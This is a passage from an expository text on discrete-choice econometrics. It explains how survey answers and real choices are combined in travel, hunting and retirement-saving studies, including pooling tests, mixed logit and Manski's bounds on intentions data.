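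The researchers asked rail, bus and car passengers about the trip they were making, then had them rank the three modes under several scenarios. For bus and car passengers, these included 13 high-grade trains a day, a 10 per cent cut in the time on the train, and both together. Excluding people who said they had no alternative left 255 real trips. The survey model used 434 first-place rankings, all from bus and car passengers, because the operator cared about who would switch.

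Bus passengers made 72 of the 255 trips in the sample, but buses carried only 1.6 per cent of the corridor's traffic. Constants fitted to this sample therefore make the bus look far more popular than it is. The researchers corrected each constant by subtracting the logarithm of the ratio of the option's sample share to its market share.

| | Real trips | Survey answers | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
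| Value of an hour on a business trip | ¥1,500 | ¥400 | ¥560 |
| Weight on more high-grade trains | no data | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Scale ratio | – | – | 1.33 |
| Log-likelihood | −149.25 | −271.18 | −427.59 |

The weight on high-grade trains shrinks as it did in the seat example, from 0.70 to 0.70/1.33 = 0.53, which is close to the joint estimate of 0.52. But the scale ratio was not significantly different from 1, so we can't conclude from these data that rescaling was necessary. With 13 high-grade trains a day, the joint model predicted that rail's share would rise from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent, or about 289,000 more trips a year, nearly 90 per cent of them from cars. It predicted that faster trains alone would attract only about 12,000 more trips a year. The forecast for faster trains is less reliable because travel time had a weight in the model only for business trips.

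The model's estimate of current rail traffic was within 0.2 per cent of the actual count. This is weak evidence for the forecasts, since the constants come from real trips and the correction for market shares makes the totals match. Comparing trips by origin and destination was a slightly harder test. Between one busy pair of districts, the model estimated rail's share at 78 per cent, while the observed share was 72 per cent.

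Morikawa and colleagues do not report a pooling test, but their log-likelihoods are enough to compute one:

LR = 2 × (427.59 − 149.25 − 271.18) = 14.3

The two sources share four weights: on time in the vehicle, on time getting to and from it, on cost, and on the extra effect of cost on business trips. That leaves three degrees of freedom and a 5 per cent threshold of 7.8, so the test rejects pooling quite clearly. The values of an hour also count against pooling, although the weight on time was imprecisely estimated in both sources. The threshold is also open to doubt, because the test treats the 434 rankings as independent when they came from at most 114 people.

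### What a rejection means

The pooling test tests the whole joint model. A rejection means that the data would be surprising if every assumption in the model were true, including the form of the utility functions and the independence of the choices. *Combining Revealed Preference Data with Stated Preference Data* (Jeon and Herriges, 2016) gives an example from moose hunting in Alberta. In 1997, Adamowicz and colleagues compared hunters' trips with their survey answers and found that the weights were equal after allowing for different noise. In 2008, von Haefen and Phaneuf used the same data and rejected equality, so the difference must come from the modelling.

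Rejecting equal weights also does not show that the difference is large. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to affect any decision. Jeon and Herriges mention two other studies that rejected equal weights even though the two kinds of data gave fairly similar estimates of what people would lose or gain from a change.

A rejection may reflect problems in the data on real choices, though people often take it as evidence against the survey. An unobserved taste for buses, for example, can distort the estimated weight on travel time. Helveston and colleagues give a similar example with cars. Stylish cars tend to cost more, and sales records rarely include style, so buyers seem to mind high prices less than they do.

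Helveston and colleagues checked the test on artificial data generated from preferences they had chosen. The test could miss bias when both sources were wrong in the same direction by the same amount. Suppose missing information about style makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, and survey respondents give price too little weight because they aren't paying. (Rescaling can't correct the respondents' error, because it affects price more than the other attributes.) Both sources would then give the same wrong estimate, and pooling them would make it look more precise.

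The test can also reject pooling when preferences are identical, if everyone chooses from the same few menus. For example, fifty thousand people buying cars in one year choose from much the same list, and an unusually handsome car attracts all of them. A logit model treats their purchases as fifty thousand independent pieces of evidence about price and size, but the evidence comes from a much smaller number of car models. The logit model therefore overstates the precision of the estimated weights, and small chance differences from the survey look significant.

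When only some attributes fail the test, the usual advice is to give those attributes a separate weight in each source and share the rest. This seems sensible if there is reason to expect trouble with a particular attribute, such as price. It is less convincing if the analyst frees one attribute after another until the test passes, because that procedure is bound to produce a pass eventually and so provides little check.

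### Several answers from one person

Many analysts estimate the scale ratio with a device that Hensher and Bradley presented in 1993, which lets standard nested logit software do the work. A nested logit sorts options into groups called nests. The value of a nest is θ × ln Σ exp(V), where the sum runs over the options inside it and θ is a parameter that the software estimates. The analyst puts each survey option in a nest of its own. The sum then has one term, and the nest is worth

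θ × ln exp(V) = θV

so the probability of choosing among these nests is the survey formula with θ in place of μ. The real options stay outside the nests, with their scale fixed at 1. Nobody ever chooses between a real option and a survey option, and the nests exist only so that the software will estimate the ratio. For this reason θ can be greater than 1 here, whereas in an ordinary nested logit such a value may be inconsistent with utility maximisation.

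Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, call this the nested logit "trick" and argue that analysts should give it up, mainly because it treats every choice as independent. A commuter who loves trains will probably pick the train in every survey question and may ride one to work as well. The nested logit treats these choices as separate evidence that trains are attractive, though they all reflect one person's taste. Morikawa and colleagues had already noted that if a person's unseen reasons carry over from one choice to the next, the usual standard errors are wrong, though the estimates still converge on the right values. If the weights also differ between people, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to do so.

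The remedy is a mixed logit, which allows tastes to vary, in a form that keeps each person's choices together. For someone who reports one real trip and answers three questions, the probability of the whole record is

P(record) = average over β of [P(trip | β) × P(answer 1 | β) × P(answer 2 | β) × P(answer 3 | β)]

The same β applies to all four choices, so in the model they tend to resemble one another. The average has no closed-form formula, so the computer approximates it by drawing values of β from an assumed distribution (500 in this study). Hensher and colleagues also let each person in the model have a lasting like or dislike of driving alone and of sharing a car, beyond what time and cost explain. Following Bhat and Castelar, they tested whether a person's actual mode of travel directly affects the survey answers, through habit or frustration with a daily bus, and found no significant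 effect.

Their data came from commuters in six Australian capitals, who described a current trip and chose among cars, existing public transport and two new modes, light rail and a busway. The mixed logit fitted much better than the nested logit, with a log-likelihood of −2,325 against −2,668. The estimated value of an hour in a car rose from A$3.81 with the nested logit to A$7.87 with the mixed logit, while the value for public transport fell from A$5.85 to A$4.77. The scale ratios were not significantly different from 1. Hensher and colleagues suggest this may be because the mixed logit explained more of what had looked like noise.

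These results show that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of data. They don't show how much of the change comes from recognising repeated answers, because the two models also differ in whether tastes vary and which constants they include. The scale parameter in the nested logit also separates public transport from cars, not the survey from real trips. Hensher and colleagues say the nested logit undervalues time in cars, but they have no independent figure to compare its estimate with.

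Studies often find that a model fits better when it lets tastes vary between people. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) combined Californian households' car choices with their survey answers about electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles. They also found that letting tastes vary gave a highly significant improvement in fit over plain logit.

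### Noise or taste?

Once the model allows people to differ, scale can again be confused with weights, now when comparing one person with another. Suppose one commuter has weights of −0.04 per minute and −0.20 per pound, and another has −0.08 and −0.40. The second may care twice as much about time and money, relative to everything else, or she may care the same amount and choose more consistently.

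Some researchers think that much apparent variety in tastes is of this second kind. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes their argument that all the weights rise or fall together across consumers, so some people's choices are simply more random than others'. The paper develops a model that allows for differences in both scale and tastes. But weights can also rise together for other reasons, since people who are busy and short of money may care more about both time and money. A mixed logit that allows the weights to be correlated can produce this pattern without any difference in noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a 2012 warning by Hess and Rose that a model that includes both kinds of variation may still fail to separate them.

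Which explanation is right may not matter for a forecast in the same setting, since both imply the same choices, but it matters when the analyst applies the survey weights to market choices. Respondents who were erratic because the questionnaire bored them should stop being erratic when they buy a ticket, while those who really care little about time and money will be just as unpredictable as they were in the survey. A long record of real trips for each respondent would in principle help to separate these cases, but most studies have only one or two trips per person.

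### People who answer as they act, and people who don't

All the models so far apply one assumption to everyone: either the two sources share weights or they don't. Jeon and Herriges suggest that it may be true of some people and not of others. They divide the population into two classes. In the consistent class, a single set of weights explains both trips and answers, up to a scale ratio. In the inconsistent class, trips and answers have separate weights. Nobody knows who belongs to which, so the probability of person i's record is

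Lᵢ = s × Lᵢ(consistent) + (1 − s) × Lᵢ(inconsistent)

where s is the consistent share of the population.

The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each person's chance of being consistent and updating the parameters. It starts with s at one half and a first guess at the weights of each class. At that value of s, a hunter whose record is three times as probable under the consistent model as under the inconsistent one has a 75 per cent chance of being consistent. The average of these chances across all people becomes the new s. The procedure then refits both classes, giving this hunter's record a weight of three-quarters in the consistent class and one quarter in the inconsistent class, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

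The data came from two surveys of moose hunters in Canada. In Alberta, hunters reported their trips to 14 areas and answered 16 questions, each offering a choice between two imaginary sites and not hunting. The Saskatchewan survey was similar. An estimated 51 per cent of hunters in Alberta and 34 per cent in Saskatchewan belonged to the consistent class. Even within this class, the survey answers were far noisier than the trips, with scale ratios of 0.19 in Alberta and 0.05 in Saskatchewan. In the Japanese study the estimated ratio was 1.33, so there seems to be no general rule about which source is noisier.

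Some hunters in the inconsistent class may act exactly as they answer, so the size of that class doesn't show that half of Alberta's hunters are inconsistent. The consistent class has only one set of main weights, with some adjustment for things such as education and hunting experience. It may fit a consistent hunter with unusual tastes badly, and he may then end up in the inconsistent class, whose weights are less constrained. The model with two classes fits far better than separate models for trips and answers, but two classes would fit better wherever tastes vary, even if every hunter were consistent. Jeon and Herriges recognise that tastes may vary within each class and try a version with subclasses on artificial data, but they leave its full development to later work.

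The method can also estimate the share of consistent people poorly when they are rare. In simulations with 1,000 people, a tenth of them consistent, the estimated share averaged 21 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 7 to 90 per cent. Apparently the method sometimes swapped the two classes. When half the people were consistent, the estimates were very accurate.

Some of the estimates for Saskatchewan are hard to believe. In the consistent class, the estimated loss from closing one hunting area was about 20 times the loss in a model that pooled everyone. An increase in moose at the same area had a high estimated value in the pooled model but almost no value in the consistent class. Jeon and Herriges hoped that knowing who was inconsistent would help researchers write better surveys, but none of the personal characteristics they tried in the Alberta data predicted which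 class a hunter belonged to.

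## How can hypothetical questions separate motives that behaviour confounds?

Older Americans with savings tend to spend them slowly, although the life-cycle model, the simplest economic theory of saving, predicts that people will run their savings down once they stop working. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, cite evidence that the richest fifth keep getting richer until about age 85. Older people may want to leave a bequest. They may also fear needing long-term care, meaning help with everyday activities such as washing, dressing and eating. In 2016, a year in a private room in an American nursing home cost $92,000 on average.

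Savings records can't show whether a retiree is saving for care or for her heirs, because the same dollar can serve either purpose. She can spend it on care if she needs to, and her heirs inherit it if she doesn't. She may therefore leave a large estate without having wanted to, or spend on a nursing home what she had been saving for her children. Her motive matters when circumstances change. If the government began to pay for good private care, a woman who had been saving for care could spend more, while one who had been saving for her children might carry on much as before.

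Some economists have tried to separate the two motives with strategic survey questions, which present detailed hypothetical choices. The economists design each question so that the answer maps to a particular parameter of a structural model. The parameters of such a model describe what people want, so they should stay the same when people's circumstances change.

### The first attempt

*The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) first works out whose motives for saving are hard to tell apart, and finds that the problem arises mostly in the middle class. In its model, people who run out of money depend on Medicaid, the public programme that pays for the care of people with almost no wealth, and they differ in how much they dislike that prospect. A healthy woman of 65 with an income of $25,000 and savings of $80,000, who spends $12,000 a year, could be saving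 because she strongly wishes to leave a bequest and has little dislike of Medicaid, or the reverse. A woman of 62 with $475,000 and an income of $50,000, who spends only $30,000, is in little danger of needing Medicaid, so only a bequest motive can explain her saving. Very poor people could not afford private care however much they saved, so dislike of Medicaid gives them no reason to save either.

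The researchers asked people two kinds of question in an online survey in September 2006. In one, the respondent imagined winning $100,000 or $250,000 and had to divide it between two locked boxes. The money in one box could pay only for private care, and the money in the other would go to her heirs when she died. In the second question, she imagined that she was 85, needed care, had exactly one year to live and owned $200,000. She could use Medicaid and leave the whole sum, or pay $50,000 for private care and leave $150,000.

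In the second question, 83 per cent chose private care. The median respondent would have given up $50,000 of the estate to avoid Medicaid. *Internet Appendix for “The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?”* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2011) reports an average of $143,000 from an earlier pilot survey. An average and a median are not directly comparable, and the pilot used a different sample, but the gap suggests that the exact amount is uncertain.

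For each of 268 single people, many combinations of the two motives fitted the person's spending equally well. From these, the researchers picked the combination that came closest to their answers to hypothetical questions. Based on spending alone, more than 90 per cent of the people could have had almost no wish to leave a bequest. Once the researchers added the answers, fewer than half had a weak bequest motive and more than a quarter had a strong one.

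Respondents without children put an average of 64 per cent of the $250,000 into the care box, compared with 47 per cent for parents. Retired people with children spend at about the same rate as similar people without, which economists had taken as evidence that bequests matter little. The survey answers cast doubt on that argument, because the two groups may be saving similar amounts for different reasons.

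This first survey had several weaknesses. Answers to the two kinds of question were only weakly correlated, at about 0.28. The second question described Medicaid care as inferior on average, which may have pushed respondents towards private care, although Ameriks and colleagues argue that it did not. They also excluded 230 of their 498 single respondents from the estimation, including 104 who spent more than the model could explain even with both motives removed.

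A more basic problem with the locked boxes was that the best division depends on what else the respondent owns. A rich woman who dreads Medicaid may put the whole prize in the bequest box because she can already afford private care. The analyst needs a full model of her finances to interpret her answer, and any mistakes in that model can distort the interpretation.

### Three utility functions

Ameriks and colleagues returned to the problem in 2020 with longer questions and a richer model. They surveyed customers of Vanguard, an investment company that also paid for the data collection, and used the answers of 1,241 single people aged 55 or over. The respondents were fairly wealthy, with median financial assets of $527,600.

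The model values money in three ways. While a person can look after herself, in good health or bad, a year's spending of c gives her

U(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

In a year when she needs care, the same spending gives her

U(c) = θ(care)^(−γ) × [c + κ(care)]^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

and when she dies, a bequest of b gives her

v(b) = θ(beq)^(−γ) × [b + κ(beq)]^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The parameter γ measures risk aversion. When γ is higher, the value of an extra dollar falls faster as her spending rises, and she will pay more to avoid a bad year.

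Despite its name, a higher multiplier θ makes an extra dollar worth less, because the formula raises θ to the power −γ. If there is no shifter and she spends the same amount in both states, a care multiplier below 1 means that an extra dollar is worth more to her when she needs care than when she is well.

Each κ is a shifter, measured here in thousands of dollars. A negative care shifter sets a floor on care spending. At −37.44, the first $37,440 only meets basic needs, and only spending above that brings benefits she can trade off against other things. A positive bequest shifter makes bequests a luxury, so she leaves nothing until she is fairly well off.

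The sixth parameter, ψ, measures how good government care is. A person who gives up all her wealth can receive this care, which is worth as much to her as spending ψ on herself while she needs care.

Each year the simulated person decides how much to spend and whether to use government care. She knows her income and the chances that she will fall ill, need care or die. The researchers set the discount factor at 0.97 instead of estimating it, because they had not designed the survey questions to reveal patience.

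### The $100,000 question

The most distinctive question concerns money in years with and without care. The respondent imagines that she is 80, lives alone, rents her home and pays her own bills. There is a 25 per cent chance that she will need help with daily activities for all of next year, and a 75 per cent chance that she will need none. She has $100,000 to divide between two plans:

- Plan C pays $4 for every dollar she puts in, but only if she needs care.
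- Plan D pays $1 for every dollar she puts in, but only if she doesn't.

If she puts $30,000 into Plan C, she will have $120,000 to spend in a year of care or $70,000 in an ordinary year.

A page of rules then removes other reasons for choosing one plan over the other. She has no other money, so her actual savings shouldn't affect the answer as they did with the locked boxes. She can't save, give away or bequeath what she doesn't spend, which eliminates the bequest motive. Insurance covers her hospital and doctors' bills, and no public care is available. An impartial third party she trusts will decide whether she needs care, so she needn't worry that Plan C will refuse to pay.

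Before answering, respondents took a multiple-choice test on the payoffs and rules, without being able to look back at the scenario. Anyone who made a mistake could review the scenario and retry the missed questions, and the survey showed the correct answer after a second mistake. Ameriks and colleagues report that the vast majority got almost all the questions right before making their choice. Most respondents could therefore follow the rules, but they may not have imagined being 80 and unable to dress themselves.

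Respondents answered on a slider that showed the money in each plan as they moved it. The slider had no starting position, because people tend to stay near whatever number they see first. Respondents had to click somewhere and then move the marker at least once. The first click had little effect on the final answer.

Most people put between $30,000 and $50,000 into Plan C. That would give them $120,000 to $200,000 in a year of care, far more than they kept for a year without it.

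### From an answer to a parameter

Suppose a respondent puts x thousand dollars into Plan C. Moving one more dollar there costs her a dollar of ordinary spending, with probability 0.75. It gains her $4 of care spending, with probability 0.25, and 0.25 × 4 = 1. At her best choice the loss and the gain are equal:

0.75 × (100 − x)^(−γ) = [θ(care) × (4x + κ(care))]^(−γ)

The researchers' main estimates are γ = 5.27, θ(care) = 0.67 and κ(care) = −37.44. Raising both sides to the power −1/γ turns 0.75 into 1.056 and leaves a simple equation:

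1.056 × (100 − x) = 0.67 × (4x − 37.44)

The solution is x = 34.98, so the model puts about $35,000 into Plan C. (The article describes the 4 as the relative price of care money, but it is the payout. If a dollar of care spending really cost $4, the floor alone would cost $149,760, more than the respondent has.)

One answer is not enough to identify two parameters. A person with no floor and a multiplier of 0.49 would also put about $35,000 into Plan C. She sees care as a time when money is especially useful, whereas the first person sees it partly as a fixed bill. The survey therefore repeats the question with different stakes and odds. In the version with a 50 per cent chance of needing care, Plan C pays $2 per dollar.

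| Version of the question | Put into Plan C: multiplier 0.67, floor of $37,440 | Put into Plan C: multiplier 0.49, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, 25% chance of care | $34,980 | $35,020 |
| $50,000, 25% chance of care | $20,850 | $17,510 |
| $100,000, 50% chance of care | $56,090 | $53,790 |

A person with no floor divides any sum in the same proportions, so halving the stake halves the amount she puts into Plan C. The person with a floor first spends $9,360 on Plan C to secure her $37,440, then divides the rest in fixed proportions. The $9,360 doesn't shrink with the stake, so when the stake is halved, the share she puts into Plan C rises from 35 to 42 per cent.

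An analyst who knows γ can run this calculation in reverse. The first two answers in the left-hand column give

θ(care) × (139.93 + κ(care)) = 68.67

θ(care) × (83.39 + κ(care)) = 30.79

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shifter and leaves θ(care) × 56.54 = 37.88, so the multiplier is 0.67. Putting this back into either line gives a shifter of −37.44.

The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the respondent had put $1,000 less into Plan C in the $50,000 version, the same two equations would give a floor of about $27,000. Averaging over 1,241 people removes most of the random error in such answers, but not an error that most people share, such as a habit of staying near the middle of a slider.

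The value of γ comes mainly from another question, and there were four types in all:

| Choice | Versions | Parameters that affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A certain $100,000 to spend this year, or an even chance of doubling it or losing a fraction; how large a loss would you risk? | 2 | γ |
| Plan C or Plan D | 3 | γ and the two care parameters |
| One year to live, in need of care: how much to spend and how much to bequeath? | 3 | Those three and the two bequest parameters |
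| The same situation, with public care available: how rich would you have to be to pay for your own? | 1 | All six |

In the first question, someone who would risk losing up to a third of her income has a γ of 2, and someone who would risk no more than 14.5 per cent has a γ of 5.27. In the third, the respondent has to divide her money between her own use and a bequest, a choice that ordinary saving lets her avoid. Under the main estimates, she would bequeath $19,000 out of $100,000, $57,000 out of $200,000, and nothing if she had less than about $50,000.

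### Fitting savings and answers together

The answers alone are enough to identify all six parameters, but Ameriks and colleagues wanted preferences that also explained how people save. They used the method of simulated moments, where a moment is a summary figure that the model should reproduce.

For any trial set of parameters, a computer works out the best spending plan for a person of each age, income, health and wealth. It then simulates 10,000 people with starting positions drawn from the survey, some of whom fall ill or need care. The researchers compared the simulated people's wealth with the respondents' at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in each of 12 age groups, which gave 36 moments. The average answers to the nine versions of the questions gave nine more. Writing g for the list of 45 gaps between model and data, the best parameters are those that minimise

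g′Wg

where W is a table of weights that sets how much each gap counts.

The travel models described earlier fit each person's choices and need a separate scale parameter for the survey. Matching average answers needs no such parameter, as long as people err upwards about as much as downwards. But this method gives all 1,241 people the same tastes, even though their answers varied widely. The model predicts that everyone would leave $57,000 out of $200,000, but many respondents would have left nothing even from that amount.

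### What each source contributes

The researchers also fitted the model to the wealth data alone and to the survey alone. The table gives the three sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets. To compare the sets, the researchers apply each one to an artificial problem in which a person divides money between a year in good health, a year of care and a bequest. The last three rows show the results.

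| | Wealth data only | Survey only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, γ | 4.41 (3.85) | 3.56 (0.03) | 5.27 (0.05) |
| Care multiplier | 0.51 (8.86) | 1.77 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.37) |
| Care shifter | −53.12 (4.75) | −63.97 (1.32) | −37.44 (0.22) |
| Bequest multiplier | 1.17 (1.07) | 1.61 (0.14) | 1.09 (0.25) |
| Bequest shifter | 14.06 (7.26) | 0.34 (1.73) | 7.83 (0.48) |
| Public care, ψ | 79.71 (7.18) | 91.68 (2.61) | 77.43 (9.49) |
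| Out of $200,000: year of care | $136,000 | $99,000 | $112,000 |
| Year in good health | $42,000 | $62,000 | $50,000 |
| Bequest | $22,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 |

The first column shows the original problem. The model fits people's wealth well, but the standard errors on risk aversion and the care multiplier are so large that almost any value would fit. The survey answers make the range much narrower. In all three fits, care has a substantial floor and the year of care gets the largest share of the money, so the importance of care doesn't come only from the survey answers.

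The survey-only and joint fits agree less well about how much people want to spend on care above the floor. In the survey-only fit, care comes with a bill of about $64,000, and an extra dollar beyond that is worth less than in an ordinary year. In the joint fit, the bill is smaller and extra dollars are worth more, but the evidence that they are worth more is weak because the joint multiplier of 0.67 is within one standard error of 1.

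The two sources also conflict on risk aversion. The survey-only fit reproduces the average answers almost exactly, and its γ of 3.56 implies that people would risk losing up to 21 per cent of their income in the even gamble. The joint fit's γ of 5.27 implies a limit of 14.5 per cent. This γ is higher than the estimate from either source alone, which can happen because changing one parameter changes which values of the others fit best. But if the model were right, both sources should lead to roughly the same γ. The gap between 3.56 and 5.27 is more than thirty times either standard error, so something in the model must be wrong for at least one of the sources. The survey-only fit also predicts too little wealth at the 75th percentile and too much at the 25th and 50th.

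When two sources conflict, the estimates depend on how much weight each one gets. The statistically optimal weights favour moments with little sampling error. Here those were the survey moments, because an average answer uses all 1,241 people, while each wealth moment comes from a single age group of about a hundred. With these weights the model matched the answers closely but predicted slightly too little wealth, so Ameriks and colleagues gave the wealth data extra weight to better match the figures that other studies use. They report similar results with the optimal weights and with a wide range of others. The standard errors in the last column are calculated as if the model were correct, so they don't reflect the disagreement between the sources.

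### How much rests on the model

The survey asks about a few amounts between $50,000 and $200,000, and the researchers use formulas to infer preferences at other amounts. The formulas assume, for example, that the same γ applies to ordinary spending, care and bequests. The researchers changed several such assumptions and refitted the model. The care floor stayed between about $34,000 and $42,000 in every case, including when they doubled or removed medical expenses and when they counted housing as wealth.

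The bequest results changed more. In the artificial problem with $200,000, the share for heirs rose from 19 to 34 per cent when the researchers fixed γ at 2, and also when they gave bequests a separate exponent of 2. No survey question identifies that exponent, so the conclusion that people value care is firmer than any estimate of how much they value bequests.

The model did well on some figures the researchers had not used to fit it. It matched the wealth of the poorest tenth of respondents almost exactly, though it underpredicted that of the richest by 10 to 15 per cent. In the model, median spending rises from about $40,000 in good health to $90,000 in a year of care, which is plausible given what nursing homes charge. With the same preferences, the model also reproduced the wealth of a representative sample of older Americans fairly well.

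The researchers used the fitted model to ask how much each motive adds to saving. They switched off one or both and looked at the average amount people left when they died:

| Motives in the model | Average bequest |
|---|---|
| Both | $505,000 |
| No wish to leave a bequest | $336,000 |
| Spending on care valued like ordinary spending | $302,000 |
| Neither | $235,000 |

Even people who care nothing for their heirs leave $336,000, mostly because they die before spending what they had set aside for themselves. Saving for care and wanting to leave a bequest matter about equally, but the total doesn't divide neatly between them because each motive strengthens the other. Someone who wants to leave a bequest loses less by saving too much for care, since their heirs get what remains.

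### The argument from insurance

Other economists, including Lockwood (2018) and Koijen, Van Nieuwerburgh and Yogo (2016), have concluded that bequests matter much more, drawing on evidence that few Americans buy insurance against the cost of long-term care. Someone who badly wants money in a year when she needs care should find such insurance attractive. Someone who wants to leave a bequest has less reason to buy it, because whatever she saves for care and doesn't need will go to her heirs. This inference is uncertain, since people may also buy insurance to protect a legacy from nursing-home bills, and the conclusion depends on the details of each model. Koijen and colleagues found a strong bequest motive and estimated that an extra dollar is worth less in poor health.

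Lockwood's estimates and the joint estimates of Ameriks and colleagues imply similar patterns of saving over a lifetime, so they are hard to tell apart from saving alone. But they imply very different answers to the question about the last year of life. With $100,000 to divide, a person with Lockwood's estimated preferences would spend about $27,000 on herself and leave $73,000 as a bequest. Under the joint estimates, she would spend $81,000 and leave $19,000. Respondents' answers were much closer to the second division, and many kept almost everything for their own care.

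Ameriks and colleagues reply to the argument from insurance by saying that the policies on sale are poor. A buyer has to keep paying premiums for years, and the insurer may contest her claim or go out of business before she makes one. People may therefore avoid these policies even if they want money for care. The survey's rules remove these defects from Plan C.

In *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2016) used strategic questions to estimate people's preferences and predict how much good insurance they would want. They also asked people directly how much they would buy. They conclude that flaws in existing policies are a significant but partial explanation for the low demand, and attribute some of the rest to errors in the model and in measurement.

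The reply therefore weakens the argument from insurance but doesn't refute it. The reply relies partly on what people say they would buy, which won't persuade anyone who trusts purchases more than answers. The 2020 model also predicts even stronger demand for ideal annuities, which pay an income for life, although very few Americans buy the annuities on offer. Better evidence would come from selling a reliable care policy at a fair price and seeing whether the people who put the most into Plan C were the ones who bought it.

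## Can survey answers help even when people do not act as they say?

An insurer selling a reliable care policy could learn from the Plan C answers even if everyone had exaggerated. Suppose people who put $50,000 into Plan C bought $25,000 of real cover, and people who put in $30,000 bought almost none. The amounts would be wrong, but the insurer could still use the answers to identify its customers. The travel models need survey answers to do more than distinguish likely buyers from others, because they apply the survey's weights to real trips.

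How much an answer shows about a person depends partly on the form of the question, and yes-or-no questions show rather little.

### What a yes or no leaves open

*The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) shows that people can give the best possible answer to a yes-or-no question about their future and still not do what they said. Suppose everyone in a class of school leavers says that they expect to be working next October, and only 51 per cent of them are. If each of them had a 51 per cent chance of working, "yes" was the best answer for all of them.

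Manski analyses a best case. The respondent knows the true chance that she will act, given what she knows on the day of the survey, and says yes if it is above one half. Later events, such as a job offer, settle what she actually does. People who say yes will then act at least half the time, and people who say no at most half the time. If a share q of the population says yes, it follows that

q/2 ≤ share who act ≤ q/2 + 1/2

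The share who act is lowest when everyone who said yes had an even chance of acting and everyone who said no had no chance. It is highest when everyone who said yes was certain to act and everyone who said no had an even chance. So even if people forecast perfectly, the share who act can fall anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide. In an American fertility survey of 1970, 40.5 per cent of women intended to have more children, and 34 per cent had more in the next five years. By Manski's formula, any share from 20 to 70 per cent would have been consistent with perfect foresight, though the demographers who ran the comparison looked for a reason why the women had overshot.

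The best case is testable, because it is contradicted if fewer than half of the people who say yes go on to act. Manski's results were mixed. In autumn 1973, about 7,100 young American men said they expected to be working a year later, and 80 per cent of them were. About 2,500 did not expect to be, and 42 per cent of them were. Both figures fit the best case, but two others fell below half. Only 16 per cent of the men who expected to take vocational courses did so, and 41 per cent of the women who intended to have their next child within two years had one. A shock that hit everybody, such as a recession, could produce figures like these even if nobody forecast badly, though Manski saw no obvious shock of this kind for the school leavers.

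Although these forecasts failed, they still helped show who was more likely to act. Men who expected to take vocational courses were about five times as likely to take them as men who did not expect to. Of the women who said they would have their next child after more than two years, 29 per cent had one within two years, compared with 41 per cent of those who had planned to.

### Asking for a percentage

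Manski proposes asking people for the percent chance that they will act. In the best case, the average of their answers equals the share who go on to act, so the 50-point range shrinks to a single number. In 1989 survey researchers very rarely asked for percentages because they thought people could not give sensible ones, but Manski doubted that they had evidence for this. For surveys that use fixed categories, *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* extends his bounds to questions with several ordered answers and applies them to predicted changes in income.

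He also distinguishes whom a voter expects to vote for from whom she would vote for if the election were today, which pollsters tend to confuse. Suppose a candidate has a medical examination tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of a clean result. A voter slightly prefers this candidate if healthy, and strongly prefers the opponent otherwise. She expects to vote for the candidate, since good news is more likely than bad. If she had to vote today, she would choose the opponent, because she would mind electing an unhealthy candidate much more than missing out on a healthy one. A hypothetical question that asks for a decision now can therefore get an answer that differs from later behaviour, even from someone who knows her own preferences perfectly.

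In *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, Blass, Lach and Manski (2010) studied how much people value a reliable electricity supply by asking for the percentage chance that they would choose each option. They asked for percentages because a survey scenario usually gives people less information than they would have when choosing for real. Percentages let respondents express the resulting uncertainty, which they can't do if they must name one option.

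An invented customer shows how percentages turn into preferences. She puts the chance that she would switch to a supplier with no power cuts at 60 per cent if it cost £5 a month more than her present one, and at 40 per cent if it cost £10 more. In a logit model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in measured utility:

ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

The extra £5 lowers her utility by 0.81, or 0.16 per pound. She finds the two suppliers equally attractive at £7.50, so that is what a supply without cuts is worth to her. If she had answered yes at £5 and no at £10, the analyst would know only that the value is between £5 and £10. With percentages, a few questions can give a separate set of weights for each person. Answers of 0 and 100 per cent have infinite log odds, so Blass and colleagues recommend an estimator based on medians, which do not depend on how far out the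 extreme answers are.

Méango and colleagues point out that the electricity study uses no real choices. Its estimates are right only if customers predict their own choices well on average. Answers given as percentages allow for what people don't yet know, but a customer who overestimates her willingness to pay will do so in percentages too.

### Two types of worker

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much illness raises the chance that people in their fifties stop working. She has a survey of 1,000 workers and a record of what they did two years later. She does not know that there are two equally common types of worker.

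| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Fall ill | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, stop work | 30 (30%) | 270 (90%) |
| Stay well | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, stop work | 80 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| Stated chance of stopping if ill | 50% | 100% |
| Stated chance of stopping if well | 20% | 70% |

Illness raises the chance of stopping by 10 points for type 1 and 30 points for type 2, so the true average effect is 20 points.

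The records alone overstate the effect of illness on stopping work. Of the 400 people who fell ill, 300 (75 per cent) stopped work, compared with 200 (33 per cent) of the 600 who stayed well. The difference is 42 points, more than twice the true effect, because three-quarters of the ill are type 2 and many of them would have stopped anyway. The same problem, an attribute that is correlated with an unseen trait, also made short bus trips look too attractive.

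The survey alone gives an average of 75 per cent if ill and 45 per cent if well, a difference of 30 points. Type 1 people overestimate how much illness would affect them, and type 2 people overestimate their chance of stopping in either case.

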